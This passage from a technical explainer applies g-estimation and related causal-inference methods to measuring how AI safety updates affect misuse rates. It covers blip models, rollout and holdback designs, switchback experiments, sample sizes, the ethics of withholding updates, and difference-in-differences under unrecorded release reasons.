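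Double robustness does not protect against a wrong blip model. Suppose the second update in the example instead lowers misuse by 10 in cohorts without the first update but by only 2 in cohorts with it. The first update alone still lowers misuse by 6. An analyst who assumes that the second update has the same effect in all cohorts will estimate that it lowers misuse by 6, even with exactly the right probabilities. Adding 6 back gives averages of 48 without the first update and 47 with it, so the first update appears to lower misuse by only 1.

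The analyst can detect this kind of mistake from the data. In the changed example, the three groups would show effects of −10, −10 and −2, which a constant effect does not fit. With longer histories, the analyst can add terms to the blip model and check whether their coefficients differ from zero. Double robustness also does not help if sequential exchangeability fails, and the analyst has no comparable way to detect that failure from the data.

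### How errors pass backwards

Each step uses the results of the steps before it, so a wrong estimate for a late update also affects the estimates for earlier ones. In the original example, an analyst might wrongly set the effect of the second update at −4. Adding back 4 instead of 10 would then give averages of 47 without the first update and 39.5 with it, so the first update would seem to have an effect of −7.5.

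The missing reduction of 6 does not cancel out, because the second update reached 75 percent of cohorts with the first update and only 50 percent of the others:

−6 + (0.75 − 0.50) × (−10 + 4) = −7.5

An analyst who assumes that the second update did nothing gets −8.5, the same result as comparing cohorts by the first update alone. If the second update had reached the same share of both groups, this mistake would not have affected the estimate for the first update. The risk of such an error is greatest when one update strongly influences who gets the next.

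With a long sequence, an error in the estimate of the last update's effect can pass into the estimate before it, and both errors can pass into the one before that. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Dynamic Treatment Effects via g-Estimation* (Lewis and Syrgkanis, 2020) analyses how fast this error can grow. It may grow exponentially with the number of periods if chance variation in one treatment decision remains strongly correlated with all later decisions, but it grows only polynomially if the correlation fades.

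### One estimate for effects that vary

Suppose an update lowers misuse by 20 in one group of cohorts and by 2 in another group of the same size. The developer gives it to half of the first group and to 5 percent of the second. If the analyst assumes a constant effect, g-estimation weights the groups as it did the pooled updates in the previous section, by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. With enough data, the estimate tends to

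(0.25 × (−20) + 0.0475 × (−2)) / (0.25 + 0.0475) ≈ −17.1

The plain average is −11. The average among cohorts that received the update is −18.4, because most of them are in the group where it works well.

The estimate is close to −18.4 only by luck. If the developer had given the update to 95 percent of the second group instead of 5 percent, the weights would be the same and the estimate would still be −17.1. But most updated cohorts would then be in the group where the update does little, and the average effect on updated cohorts would be −8.2. A developer who reported −17.1 as that average would report more than twice the true effect.

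*On estimands in sequential target trial emulation* (Gervasoni, De Bus and colleagues, 2026) shows that when untreated patients can start treatment at any of several times, the constant-effect estimate gives more weight to those who remain untreated for longer, since they enter more comparisons. It also gives more weight to patients whose treatment is hardest to predict. These two groups may not be the patients a doctor cares about.

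Gervasoni and colleagues recommend choosing which average effect to estimate before choosing the estimation method. Suppose 10 cohorts are eligible for an update in January and 6 in February, and the update lowers misuse by 12 in January and by 4 in February. The average effect is −8 if the two months count equally, which suits a question about a typical month. It is −9 if every eligible cohort counts equally, which suits a question about a typical cohort awaiting the update.

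G-estimation can address this problem by letting the blip differ between groups. The analyst in our example would then get estimates of −20 and −2 and could combine them into whichever average the developer needs. However, the −2 may be imprecise, because only 5 percent of that group received the update.

### G-estimation with machine learning

A developer may record hundreds of facts about each cohort's traffic, such as languages, topics, times of day and refusal counts. Ordinary regression can't handle more variables than there are cohorts, and the analyst may not know which variables influenced the release decisions. Lewis and Syrgkanis developed a version of g-estimation that can use machine learning to make the predictions.

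1. Divide the cohorts randomly into two halves.
2. On one half, train models that use the history before each update to predict final misuse, that update and every later update.
3. Apply these models to the other half and subtract the predictions from the actual values, leaving residuals. Then swap the halves, so that every cohort has residuals.
4. Regress the misuse residual on the residual of the last update. The slope is the last update's effect.
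5. Go back one update. Take the misuse residual given the history before that update, and subtract the effect of the last update multiplied by its own residual given the same history. Regress the result on the residual of the earlier update, and repeat until the first update.

In the last step of the example, no history exists before the first update, so the best prediction for every cohort is the overall average, which is 40.75 for misuse and 0.625 for the second update. Cohorts with the first update averaged 36.5 for misuse, so their misuse residual is −4.25, and their residual for the second update is 0.75 − 0.625 = 0.125. Removing the second update's effect gives −4.25 − (−10 × 0.125) = −3. The same calculation gives +3 for cohorts without the first update. The residual of the first update is 0.5 for cohorts that received it and −0.5 for those that did not, so the slope is (−3 − 3) /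 (0.5 + 0.5) = −6.

Splitting the sample matters because flexible models partly memorize their training cohorts. Estimating effects from those same cohorts would make the residuals too small and could make the estimates wrong. Using residuals also limits the bias from imperfect predictions, because small prediction errors affect the estimate only when multiplied together. If the errors are about a tenth, the bias is on the order of a hundredth.

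This protection allows for small errors in both predictions, whereas double robustness allows for any error in one as long as the other model is correct. In return, the prediction models do not depend on the unknown effects, so the analyst can train them once at the start. In earlier doubly robust versions, the prediction of blipped-down misuse generally depended on the effect being estimated. Lewis and Syrgkanis identify this dependence as a leading reason why practitioners did not use the doubly robust correction.

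Lewis and Syrgkanis's method gives valid confidence intervals even when there are far more traffic variables than cohorts, provided the predictions are accurate enough and there are few treatments and periods. The analyst still has to specify the blip, but extensions of the method offer some help. One uses methods such as random forests to learn how effects vary with fixed characteristics, such as a cohort's region. Another chooses automatically among many possible terms in the blip model.

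The analyst still has to decide which variables belong in the history. If the model for the first update includes refusal counts from after that update's release, the result will have post-treatment bias no matter how accurate the predictions are. The main version also requires many separate units. Lewis and Syrgkanis extend it to a single unit followed for a long time, but only if the process that generates the data stays stable, which is hard to believe of an AI product whose model and users keep changing.

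### Standard errors

The ordinary-regression recipe produces a standard error at each step, but those after the first step are unreliable because the software treats the subtracted effects as known when they are only estimates. In the example, an error of 2 in the second update's effect shifts the estimate for the first update by 0.5.

The bootstrap avoids this problem by repeating the whole analysis on resampled data. The analyst draws 1,600 cohorts at random from the original 1,600, so some appear several times and others not at all, then reruns every step, including fitting the prediction models. The analyst repeats this process perhaps 1,000 times. The range of the middle 95 percent of the estimates is an approximate 95 percent confidence interval.

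The bootstrap should resample whole cohorts, each with its complete record. Resampling individual months would separate updates from their carryover and treat repeated measurements of one cohort as independent. Liang and colleagues suggest resampling whole individuals for inverse probability weighting, and Granger and colleagues list the bootstrap as an option for g-estimation. If the developer updates all of a region's cohorts in one decision, the analyst should resample regions instead.

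A formula called the sandwich estimator is faster, but its accuracy depends on the version of g-estimation. In simulations by Liang and colleagues, the estimated effect of the last of three treatments had a true standard deviation of 0.014. The formula gave 0.014 when the analysis subtracted the predicted mean of the outcome, but 0.046, more than three times the true value, when it did not.

### Comparison with the other g-methods

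In the example, the other two g-methods also give an effect of −6 for the first update. Both estimate average misuse without the second update.

Inverse probability weighting uses only the cohorts that did not get the second update, and weights each by one divided by its probability of not getting it. Among cohorts without the first update, the 300 with low probing each count 1.33 times and the 100 with high probing each count 4 times. Each group then counts as 400 cohorts, and the weighted average across both groups is 50. Cohorts with the first update average 44.

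The g-formula instead weights the averages by the share of cohorts at each level of probing. Without the first update, half the cohorts have low probing and average 30, and the other half have high probing and average 70, so the overall average is again 50. With the first update, all cohorts have high probing and average 44.

The methods differ in what the analyst has to model.

| Method | What has to be right | Typical problem |
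|---|---|---|
| G-estimation | The blip model, and the model for either the update probabilities or blipped-down misuse | A blip model that is too simple |
| Inverse probability weighting | The update probabilities, and usually a model of average misuse under each sequence of updates | A few cohorts with very large weights |
| G-formula | Models for how traffic evolves and how misuse depends on it | Errors in one of many models |

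Weights become large when an update is nearly certain or nearly impossible for some cohorts. If only 2 percent of high-probing cohorts had gone without the second update, each of those few would count 50 times. In g-estimation, cohorts with such extreme update probabilities have little influence. Vansteelandt and Joffe give formulas for the precision of both methods when there is a single treatment with the same effect for everyone. By these formulas, if the update probabilities were 0.5 and 0.05 in two equal groups, weighting would need almost twice as many cohorts as g-estimation for the same precision. But when effects differ between cohorts, weighting still estimates the plain average effect, which was −11 in the earlier example, whereas g-estimation that assumes a constant effect tends to −17.1.

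Liang and colleagues compared g-estimation and weighting in 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 5,000 patients and three treatment periods. The treatment was how regularly patients took a drug, measured on a continuous scale. In one scenario, treatment strongly affected a later health measure that affected the next treatment, while in another it had no effect on that measure. The table gives results for the effect of the first treatment on the final outcome. The true effect was −0.993.

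| Scenario and method | Average estimate | Typical error | 95% intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feedback, weighting | −1.032 | 0.118 | 85% |
| Strong feedback, g-estimation | −0.994 | 0.018 | 95% |
| No such feedback, weighting | −0.996 | 0.058 | 96% |
| No such feedback, g-estimation | −0.994 | 0.016 | 95% |

The typical error is the root mean squared error, which combines bias and random variation. With strong feedback, weighting had more than six times the typical error of g-estimation. The weights were so uneven that the 5,000 patients typically provided about as much information as 246 equally weighted ones, and 1 percent of the patients had 28 percent of the total weight.

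These results probably overstate the advantage of g-estimation for safety updates. The simulations used continuous treatments, which are especially difficult for weighting, whereas an update is either released or withheld. They also used a correct blip model for g-estimation. G-estimation's precision is misleading when its assumptions fail. When Liang and colleagues hid a confounder from both methods, the average g-estimate moved to −0.918, and only 5 percent of its intervals contained the true value. Weighting's intervals still contained it 90 percent of the time, mainly because they were so wide.

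Granger and colleagues studied treatments that patients either take or do not take, which are closer to updates. They simulated two drugs over several years in nine scenarios, with 1,000 datasets of 10,000 people per scenario. They compared the three g-methods and two approaches that stop following people once they change treatment. In eight scenarios, all five methods were approximately unbiased. G-estimation and weighting were usually about equally precise, and tended to be more precise than the g-formula. Weighting became less precise than g-estimation when a confounder strongly predicted who took one of the drugs.

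The methods also gave fairly similar estimates for real patients. Liang and colleagues analysed 13,285 people taking statins, which lower LDL cholesterol. Using g-estimation, they estimated that taking the drug as prescribed, rather than not at all, lowered LDL cholesterol by 19 percent at the third measurement. Weighting gave 17 or 24 percent, depending on how they calculated the weights. Treatment guidelines often cite reductions of 30 to 50 percent, so the methods' agreement does not show that either is right. Both rely on the same prescription records, which do not show whether patients took their tablets, and both could miss the same confounders.

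In the ninth scenario of Granger and colleagues, one drug became less effective the longer people took it. The true benefit of continuous use fell from 1.00 after one year to 0.26 after five. All three g-methods were biased because their models gave each year's treatment the same effect, however long a person had already taken the drug. The two approaches that stop following people who change treatment were unbiased, but they can lose most of the data. In the simplest scenario, only 3 percent of people who started on the second drug alone were still on it alone after five years.

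The g-methods failed here because of the chosen models, and Granger and colleagues note that a blip model can allow for declining effects. Allowing for decline also makes sense for safety updates, whose effects may fade as users find workarounds. An analyst who assumes that an update works as well in its sixth month as in its first could misestimate that update's effect and, through blipping down, the effects of earlier updates.

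## Which rollouts carry information about an update's effect

The rollout determines how many non-updated cohorts, if any, g-estimation can compare with updated ones, and how long those cohorts go without the update.

### A launch to everyone at once

Suppose a developer releases an update to all its cohorts on March 1. Each cohort's history includes the date, so its probability of getting the update given that history is 1 on March 1 and 0 on every other day. The update residual in the estimating equation, Aₘ − pₘ, is therefore always zero. This makes every term in the equation zero for any effect the analyst tries, so an effect of −20 satisfies it as well as an effect of +20, however many cohorts there are.

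Positivity rules out this situation. With "no further updates" as the reference regime, the condition that Shahn and colleagues give becomes

P(Aₘ = 0 | Hₘ = h) > 0 for every history h that occurs

Cohorts with any given history must have had some chance of not getting the update. They need not have had a chance of getting it, because a blip describes only cohorts that did get it. If a developer sends an update to every high-probing cohort and to half of the others, the analyst can estimate the blip only for the others.

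A different reference regime can sometimes satisfy the condition. In the earlier case, average misuse is 60 with neither update, 45 with only the first, 50 with only the second and 40 with both. If the developer gives the first update to a random half of the cohorts and later launches the second to everyone, final average misuse is 40 in the cohorts that got both updates and 50 in those that got only the second. The difference, −10, is the first update's blip when the reference regime is "everyone gets the second update". The blip under "no further updates" is −15, which cannot be estimated from measurements taken after the second launch.

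Software will often still report an estimate for a simultaneous launch. Shahn and colleagues note that positivity is not strictly necessary when the blip follows a formula with a few unknown numbers, because data from one date can then inform the estimate for another. For example, a developer staggers one update, which lowers misuse by 8, and launches the next to everyone at once. If the model gives both updates the same immediate effect, the software reports −8 for the second one too. It would still report −8 if the second update had raised misuse by 8 in every cohort, because that estimate depends entirely on the assumption that the two updates work equally well.

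If the history leaves out the date, g-estimation also produces an estimate, but it is again the before-after comparison. Suppose no cohort has the update in February and all have it in March. A model without dates gives every cohort a 0.5 probability of having the update in each month. The residuals are then −0.5 in February and 0.5 in March, and the estimate equals average misuse in March minus average misuse in February.

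The problem can be harder to notice with ordinary regression. Vansteelandt and Joffe show that ordinary regression works like g-estimation with the update probabilities replaced by a straight-line approximation. Suppose the probability of an update is 0, 0.5, 1 and 1 at four rising levels of probing, with equally many cohorts at each. The best-fitting line gives 0.1, 0.45, 0.8 and 1.15. Every cohort at the two highest levels received the update, so there are no cohorts without it to compare them with. Yet their residuals (1 minus the fitted value) are 0.2 and −0.15, so they still affect the estimate. The regression extrapolates from cohorts with less probing, which works only if its model of misuse also holds where probing is heavy. G-estimation with the right probabilities gives these cohorts no weight, because their residuals are zero.

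Other rollouts leave some cohorts without the update for a time, or take it away again.

| Rollout | What the analyst can estimate | How long carryover is visible |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | Nothing | Never |
| Staggered, in random order | The effect of first getting the update | Until the last wave |
| One lasting holdback | The combined effect of all updates since it began | Until it ends |
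| New random draw at each update | Each update's blip, and how updates interact | Until hardly any cohorts have skipped all later updates |
| Switching one deployment back and forth | The new model all the time against the old model all the time | Only up to a limit assumed in advance |

### Staggered release

Many developers release updates gradually for engineering reasons, which also creates a comparison group. Suppose a developer has 40 regions and updates ten of them every two weeks, in random order. The information from each update date is proportional to np(1 − p), where n is the number of regions still without the update going into that date and p is each one's probability of getting it that day.

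| Date | Regions waiting | Probability of update | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 0 | 40 | 0.25 | 7.5 |
| Week 2 | 30 | 0.33 | 6.7 |
| Week 4 | 20 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| Week 6 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

The last ten regions are useful only while they wait. When their turn comes, no region remains to compare them with.

This design identifies the effect of first getting the update, among regions that got it. The effect can depend on anything in a region's history up to the day it got the update, such as whether probing was already rising. The analyst can follow carryover for six weeks in the first wave, four in the second and two in the third.

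We can extend this period with a model in which the effect depends only on the time since release. In week 8, the first wave has had the update for eight weeks and the last wave for two. Suppose misuse that week is 3 higher in the first wave than in the last, and the comparison in week 2 showed that the update lowers misuse by 10 after two weeks. The estimated effect after eight weeks is then −10 + 3 = −7. But if workarounds had already reached the last wave before it received the update, the update may have lowered misuse there by only 6 after two weeks. The true effect after eight weeks would then be −6 + 3 = −3, less than half the size of the estimate.

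Staggering a rollout by subscription tier adds little information about the update's effect. If free users get the update in week 0 and paying users in week 2, tier and date together determine who has it. Free and paying users probably differ in how much they misuse the model, so the analyst has to include tier in the history, and every update probability is again 0 or 1. Staggering within each tier avoids this. Staggering by region causes less trouble when there are many regions and they get the update in random order, because the analyst then does not have to adjust for region.

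The interval between updates limits which effects the analyst can estimate. Once the last region has the first update, every later blip is an effect in cohorts that already had it, so the analyst can't estimate from the data how the second update would have worked without the first.

### Holdbacks and repeated randomization

A holdback is a randomly chosen group of users that the developer keeps on the old model for a time after everyone else gets the update. The two groups can be compared for as long as the developer keeps the holdback in place. Held-back users can still learn workarounds from updated users, and *Population Interference In Panel Experiments* (Han, Bojinov and Basse, 2021) shows that carryover makes this kind of contamination harder to handle.

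A holdback that lasts through several updates measures their combined effect. In the example with rates of 60, 45, 50 and 40, it would compare cohorts that received neither update, at 60, with cohorts that received both, at 40. The difference of −20 is the sum of the two blips, −15 and −5. To estimate the blips separately, the developer also needs cohorts that received the first update but not the second.

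Drawing a new random group of cohorts to receive each update produces every combination of updates. If each of 1,600 cohorts has an even chance of receiving each of two updates, about 400 will fall into each of four groups: both updates, only the first, only the second, and neither. The analyst can then estimate the carryover of the first update, the effect of the second, and how much one changes the effect of the other.

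However, the number of combinations doubles with each update. Six updates give 64 combinations, which leaves 25 of the 1,600 cohorts in each. Only one cohort in 32, or about 50 in total, will have skipped all five updates after the first, so a direct estimate of the first update's effect without later updates is imprecise. With a 5 percent holdback at each update, the share that skips all five falls to 3 in 10 million. The analyst can then estimate the first update's carryover only by blipping down the later updates, which means subtracting their estimated effects from the outcome, and the result depends on having modelled those effects correctly.

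If each version builds on the last, the analyst should record the version each cohort is running instead of each release.

### Micro-randomized trials

Health researchers randomize much more often in micro-randomized trials, where a phone app randomly sends or withholds a message, such as a suggestion to take a walk, hundreds or even thousands of times per person. Boruvka, Almirall and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health*, define two kinds of effect for these trials. The proximal effect is a message's effect on the next measurement, and the lag-k effect is its effect on the measurement k occasions later.

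Lagged effects resemble blips, but a blip sets later treatments by a chosen reference regime, usually none. A lag-k effect lets later treatments follow as they did in the trial. In the example above, the first update lowers misuse by 15 if the second never comes and by 10 if it does. If the trial gives the second update to half the cohorts regardless of their history, the lagged effect of the first is

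0.5 × (−15) + 0.5 × (−10) = −12.5

If 90 percent of cohorts get the second update, the same calculation gives −10.5. The updates and users are the same in both trials, and only the probability of getting the second update differs. Boruvka and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report how treatments were distributed alongside each estimate. A developer planning a different release schedule could reuse the blip more easily than either trial's estimate.

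The effects also differ in that a blip is an average among cohorts with the same full history, whereas the proximal effect of Boruvka and colleagues is averaged over all of the history except a few variables of interest. If an update lowers misuse by 14 in the 30 percent of cohorts with high probing and by 10 elsewhere, its proximal effect averaged over probing is −11.2. An analyst can estimate this average without modelling how the effect depends on probing, but a blip model that left out probing would be wrong.

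Even when treatment is randomized, a standard regression can give a biased estimate if the chance of treatment depends on a variable that also changes the treatment's effect. Boruvka and colleagues simulated such trials with a true average effect of −0.20. When the variable changed the effect strongly, a standard regression for repeated measurements gave an average estimate of −0.10, and its 95 percent intervals contained the true effect 78 percent of the time. A method that used the known treatment probabilities gave −0.20, and its intervals contained the true effect 95 percent of the time. A developer who gives high-probing cohorts a 75 percent chance of an update and the others a 25 percent chance faces the same situation, and should store those probabilities with the data.

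A developer may retrain its model for safety only a few times a year, whereas an app can send phone messages several times a day. Most of the information about an update's effect therefore has to come from having many cohorts rather than many occasions.

### Switching one deployment back and forth

Some companies can't divide their users into separate groups. A ride-hailing company that tests a new pricing rule on half the drivers in a city also changes conditions for the other half. The company can instead switch the whole city between the old and new rules at random times, which is called a switchback experiment.

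Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, work out how often to switch treatments. They assume that a treatment affects outcomes for at most m further periods. Their estimator uses only periods whose treatment matches that of all m periods before them, and weights each by one divided by the probability of such a run. More frequent switching allows more independent coin flips but leaves fewer unbroken runs. In the design with the smallest worst-case variance, a fair coin flip sets the treatment about once every m periods, with longer blocks at the start and end. For 12 periods and m = 2, the flips come at periods 1, 5, 7 and 9.

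The design estimates the effect of always using the new version instead of the old one, but it doesn't divide this effect into blips. In one set of simulations, a treatment added 1 to the outcome immediately and 1 in each of the next two periods, and the design recovered the total of 3. Doubling any one of the three parts gave the same estimate of 4, so the estimate was not enough to identify which part had changed.

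The estimate and its variance depend on the value assumed for m, the number of periods carryover lasts. When Bojinov and colleagues assumed one period in these simulations instead of the true two, the average estimate fell from 3 to 2. Assuming three periods left the average estimate correct but raised its variance by half. Overestimating m is therefore safer than underestimating it, but when carryover lasts nearly as long as the experiment, the variance becomes too large for the estimate to be useful.

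The data can help choose m, but only in a long experiment. In a simulated series with two periods of carryover, the researchers tested the false hypothesis that carryover lasts at most one period. They could not reject it after 1,020 periods, but rejected it at the 5 percent level after 2,010. They recommend an experiment more than 100 times as long as the carryover, which is a little over eight days for surge pricing, whose effect fades in about two hours, and almost eight years for workarounds that take four weeks to spread.

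Learned workarounds are a more serious problem, because users still remember them after a switch back to the old model. Suppose the misuse rate is 50 on the old model and the new one lowers it to 40 at first. Users then find phrasings that raise the rate by 6 on the new model and by 4 on the old one.

| | Old model | New model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before users learn | 50 | 40 | −10 |
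| After users learn, while switching continues | 54 | 46 | −8 |
| Permanent adoption against never adopting | 50 | 46 | −4 |

After the first few blocks, the experiment's estimated difference stays at −8, twice the reduction that permanent adoption would achieve. Misuse in the old-model periods no longer matches what it would be if the update had never existed. This kind of carryover never ends, so no value of m is large enough.

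Switching many cohorts separately improves precision. In *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation*, Missault, Masoero and colleagues (2025) propose designs for online shops in which the same share of items has the treatment at every step and each item has it equally often. In simulations and on real shopping data, these designs gave more accurate estimates than switching each item independently. To handle carryover, they discard a "burn-in" period at the start, but they too need to know how long carryover lasts, and they warn that users may remember past treatments. If users learn permanently, discarding the first weeks would make the estimates worse, because those are the only weeks in which some users on the old model have not yet met the new refusals. If a fair coin assigns each cohort to the old or new model every week, only about 50 of 1,600 cohorts will never have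 had the new model after five weeks.

Switchbacks suit changes whose effects end soon after the developer turns them off. They might work for a filter that silently checks responses for known malware, but probably not for a retrained model that users notice and discuss.

When a developer has one deployment and never randomized anything, one possible approach is *Model-Twin Randomization (MoTR)* (Daza and Schneider, 2023), which estimates causal effects within a single person. The data are 222 days of sleep and step counts from one author's Fitbit. The method fits a model of how the outcome depends on its recorded causes, then uses the model to simulate a trial in which exercise or sleep varies at random. It assumes a stable effect that recurs, and it needs positivity within the person, meaning that active and inactive days both occur under similar circumstances. Exercise varies from day to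 day, but an update usually arrives once and stays, so the old model occupies all the early dates and the new one all the later dates, however long the daily record of misuse is.

### How many cohorts and conversations

Small holdbacks are popular because they leave few users on the old model, but they provide less information per cohort. If the effect is constant and misuse varies equally in all groups, the formula that Vansteelandt and Joffe give for g-estimation's precision becomes

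variance = σ² / [n × p(1 − p)]

where n is the number of cohorts, p is the share that gets the update and σ² is the variance of misuse that history does not explain. The table shows how many cohorts give the same precision as 1,600 divided evenly.

| Share held back | p(1 − p) | Cohorts needed | Compared with an even split | Cohorts held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1,600 | 1 | 800 |
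| 5% | 0.0475 | 8,421 | 5.3 times | 421 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 40,404 | 25 times | 404 |

For a developer with plenty of cohorts, moving from an even split to a 5 percent holdback almost halves the number that go without the update, for the same margin of error. Moving from 5 to 1 percent lowers that number by only another 17 and requires almost five times as many cohorts in total. If the total is fixed, the margin of error is five times as wide with a 1 percent holdback as with an even split.

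The number of conversations matters too, because misuse is rare. Suppose a developer wants to detect a fall from 50 to 40 cases per 100,000 conversations. It wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall if it is real (the power) and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if there is none. With r₀ and r₁ for the rates without and with the update, the number of conversations in each arm is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [r₀(1 − r₀) + r₁(1 − r₁)] / (r₀ − r₁)² ≈ 706,000

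The whole test then rests on a difference between about 353 cases and 282.

This calculation treats conversations as independent, but someone who has misused the model once is more likely to do it again. If each account has 20 conversations and the correlation between any two of them is 0.1, the required number of conversations grows by a factor of 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9, to about 2.05 million per arm, or roughly 102,000 accounts.

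Even this many conversations is too few if the developer assigns updates to whole cohorts. Suppose each cohort has a million conversations, and underlying misuse rates vary across cohorts with a standard deviation of 10 per 100,000 because their users and languages differ. Chance adds little to this variation, because each cohort has hundreds of misuse cases. The formula then gives about 17 cohorts per arm, or 17 million conversations. Collecting ten or a hundred times as many conversations from each cohort would only reduce the number of cohorts per arm to 16.

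Knowing more about each cohort beforehand is more useful. If earlier misuse and traffic predict three quarters of the variance between cohorts, the formula gives about five cohorts per arm, although it underestimates the number needed when there are so few.

Answering a question about a sequence of updates takes more cohorts than answering one about a single update. To find out whether the first update changes the second one's effect, the analyst has to compare two differences instead of two averages. If each update is assigned with probability one half, detecting a change of 5 in the effect takes four times as many cohorts as detecting an effect of 5.

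### The harm of withholding an update

If a safety update works, every holdback allows some misuse that the developer could have prevented. In the test with 2.05 million conversations per arm, withholding the update from one arm would allow about 205 more cases of misuse. Some of those cases may be scam messages or working malware, and the people they hurt, unlike most patients in a drug trial, did not consent to the risk. Victims of fraud will not know that an experiment took place.

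The argument for a holdback is that the developer doesn't yet know whether the update works. It may do nothing in real use, or it may raise misuse. If all users get the update at once, g-estimation can't distinguish these cases from success. The developer may then keep building on an update that fails, while harmless users put up with its refusals for no benefit. This argument is weaker when there is already good evidence that the update prevents serious harm, and it doesn't justify a holdback too small to detect a plausible effect.

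A developer who already plans a gradual release can randomize the order of the regions without delaying the update for the average region, but gives up the chance to send it first where misuse is worst. The developer can keep part of that advantage by giving high-misuse regions a higher probability of getting the update early, as long as no region's place is certain and the probabilities are recorded.

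Where a separate holdback is necessary, a short one does less harm but misses slow carryover. Two weeks may be enough to measure how users respond to new refusals, but not to see workarounds that appear in the fourth week. The developer can end the holdback in stages, for example by updating most of the group after two weeks and the rest after eight. It can also set a rule in advance for stopping early if the benefit becomes clear. The rule has to account for repeated checks, since checking every day until a difference appears makes false alarms much more likely.

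The most dangerous categories, such as help with biological weapons, should not be part of a holdback. One case could do more harm than hundreds of scam messages, and an experiment would reveal little because detecting even a halving of the rate, from 1 case per million conversations to 0.5, would take about 47 million independent conversations per arm. A retrained model can't be split by category, so the developer would have to route the most dangerous requests from held-back users to the new model, or apply the same strict filter to both arms. The estimate then describes the update's effect on the remaining categories.

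The developer can also exclude cohorts from randomization. Micro-randomized trials similarly exclude people who are unavailable, such as participants who are driving when a message would distract them. The app sends them nothing, and Boruvka and colleagues define the effect only for people available at that moment. With a safety update, by contrast, cohorts excluded for signs of organized fraud would always get the update. The analyst therefore can't estimate its effect in those cohorts, where it may matter most. Earlier updates can also change which cohorts qualify for exclusion, so the analyst has to record each cohort's status before every draw and keep it in the history.

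## When updates are released for reasons the data do not record

G-estimation has so far relied on sequential exchangeability, the assumption that release decisions are unrelated to potential outcomes given the recorded history. But developers often release updates for reasons that are not in the dataset.

Suppose a bank privately reports that scammers in one region are using the model, and the developer updates that region first. Misuse there would have been high next month without the update. The traffic data don't include the bank's report, so the analyst compares the region with others that have fewer scammers and underestimates how much the update reduced misuse. Press attention can cause the same error. An article about a jailbreak may push the developer to release an update in the countries where people read it, and some of those readers will try the jailbreak.

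If a red team, a group that a developer asks to attack its own model, gets harmful answers in Portuguese, the developer may update Portuguese-speaking cohorts first. This violates sequential exchangeability if users were about to discover the same weakness, because misuse in those cohorts would then have risen without the update. If nobody else would have found the weakness, the assumption is not violated, because the finding influenced the release but not misuse.

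Business customers can often delay an update, so the decision is only partly the developer's. A hospital that tests every new version for months probably has little misuse. A reseller may instead wait because its users like weak refusals. Either kind of customer could dominate the non-updated group, so the estimate of the update's effect could be too high or too low.

Some of these reasons are missing from the data only because nobody wrote them down. A developer can log why it chose each date and each cohort, and an analyst can count news articles by country afterwards. To handle reasons that remain unrecorded, the analyst needs a different assumption.

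### Comparing changes instead of levels

Suppose the cohorts about to receive an update have a misuse rate of 80 in the month before it, and the other cohorts have a rate of 50. In the month after, the updated cohorts have a rate of 73 and the others 55.

Comparing levels: 73 − 55 = +18

Comparing changes: (73 − 80) − (55 − 50) = −12

The update appears to have raised misuse by 18 when we compare levels, and to have lowered it by 12 when we compare trends. The second calculation, which economists call difference-in-differences, relies on parallel trends, the assumption that updated and non-updated cohorts would have changed by the same amount without the update. Here that means the updated cohorts would have gone from 80 to 85. If a hidden reason for the release raises their misuse by the same amount in both months, the subtraction removes that amount, however large it is.

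Statisticians had previously shown how to identify the blips of a structural nested mean model only by assuming that there are no hidden confounders. Shahn and colleagues prove that a form of parallel trends is also enough. With "no further updates" as the reference regime, it requires that for every update m and every later month k,

E[Yₖ(past, 0, none) − Yₖ₋₁(past, 0, none) | Hₘ, Aₘ]

is the same whether Aₘ is 1 or 0. In words, take cohorts with the same history, some of which get update m. If none of them had received this update or any later one, misuse would have changed by the same average amount in both groups.

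The estimating equation changes in one place. Let Uₘₖ be misuse in month k after blipping down update m and all later updates. The analyst now looks for the effects at which

(Aₘ − pₘ) × (Uₘₖ − Uₘ,ₖ₋₁ − uₘₖ) averages zero over all cohorts

where pₘ is still the predicted probability of the update, and uₘₖ is now the predicted change in blipped-down misuse instead of its predicted level. If half the cohorts in the example got the update and we set the predicted change to zero, the equation for an effect ψ is

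0.5 × (−7 − ψ) − 0.5 × 5 = 0

and the solution is −12. Double robustness carries over, so the estimate needs only one of the two predictions to be right.

The developer has to measure misuse before and after every release decision, which it did not do in the example of 1,600 cohorts.

Estimating carryover takes one more step. Suppose that in the following month, half of the updated cohorts receive a second update and none of the others do. Misuse falls by 7 in the half with both updates and rises by 1 in the half with only the first, so the second update's estimated effect is −8. The average across both halves is now 70, and blipping down the second update raises it to 74, because only half of these cohorts received it. Cohorts with no update have meanwhile gone from 55 to 57. Since the month before the first update, the updated cohorts have changed by −6 and the others by +7, so the first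 update's estimated effect in its second month is −13. Any difference between the two groups' underlying trends accumulates in this estimate each month, so a difference of 1 a month would put the estimated carryover after six months off by 6.

The parallel trends assumption also depends on the scale. The non-updated cohorts rose by 5, or 10 percent. If misuse would have grown by the same percentage in both groups without the update, the updated cohorts would have reached 88 instead of 85, and the effect would be −15. The data from these two months fit both assumptions equally well. The choice matters less when the two groups start at similar levels.

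### Updates that follow a spike

Developers often release an update because misuse has just jumped. Unusually high figures tend to fall back on their own (regression to the mean), so the parallel trends assumption then fails.

Labour economists have known a mirror image of this problem since the 1970s. Ashenfelter found that people's earnings tended to drop shortly before they joined a job training programme. Zhang (2026) explains in *Causal Inference under Dynamic Selection and Latent Heterogeneity* that if the drop was temporary, earnings would have recovered without any training, so anyone comparing trends would credit the recovery to the programme.

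*Parallel Trends and Dynamic Choices* (Marx, Tamer and Tang, 2022) includes a simple case that shows how restrictive the parallel trends assumption can be. Applied to misuse, each cohort's misuse is either high or normal, and the developer releases the update to exactly the high cohorts. Without the update, misuse in the high cohorts could only have stayed high or fallen, while misuse in the normal cohorts could only have stayed normal or risen. The two trends are therefore equal only if misuse would not have changed in any cohort.

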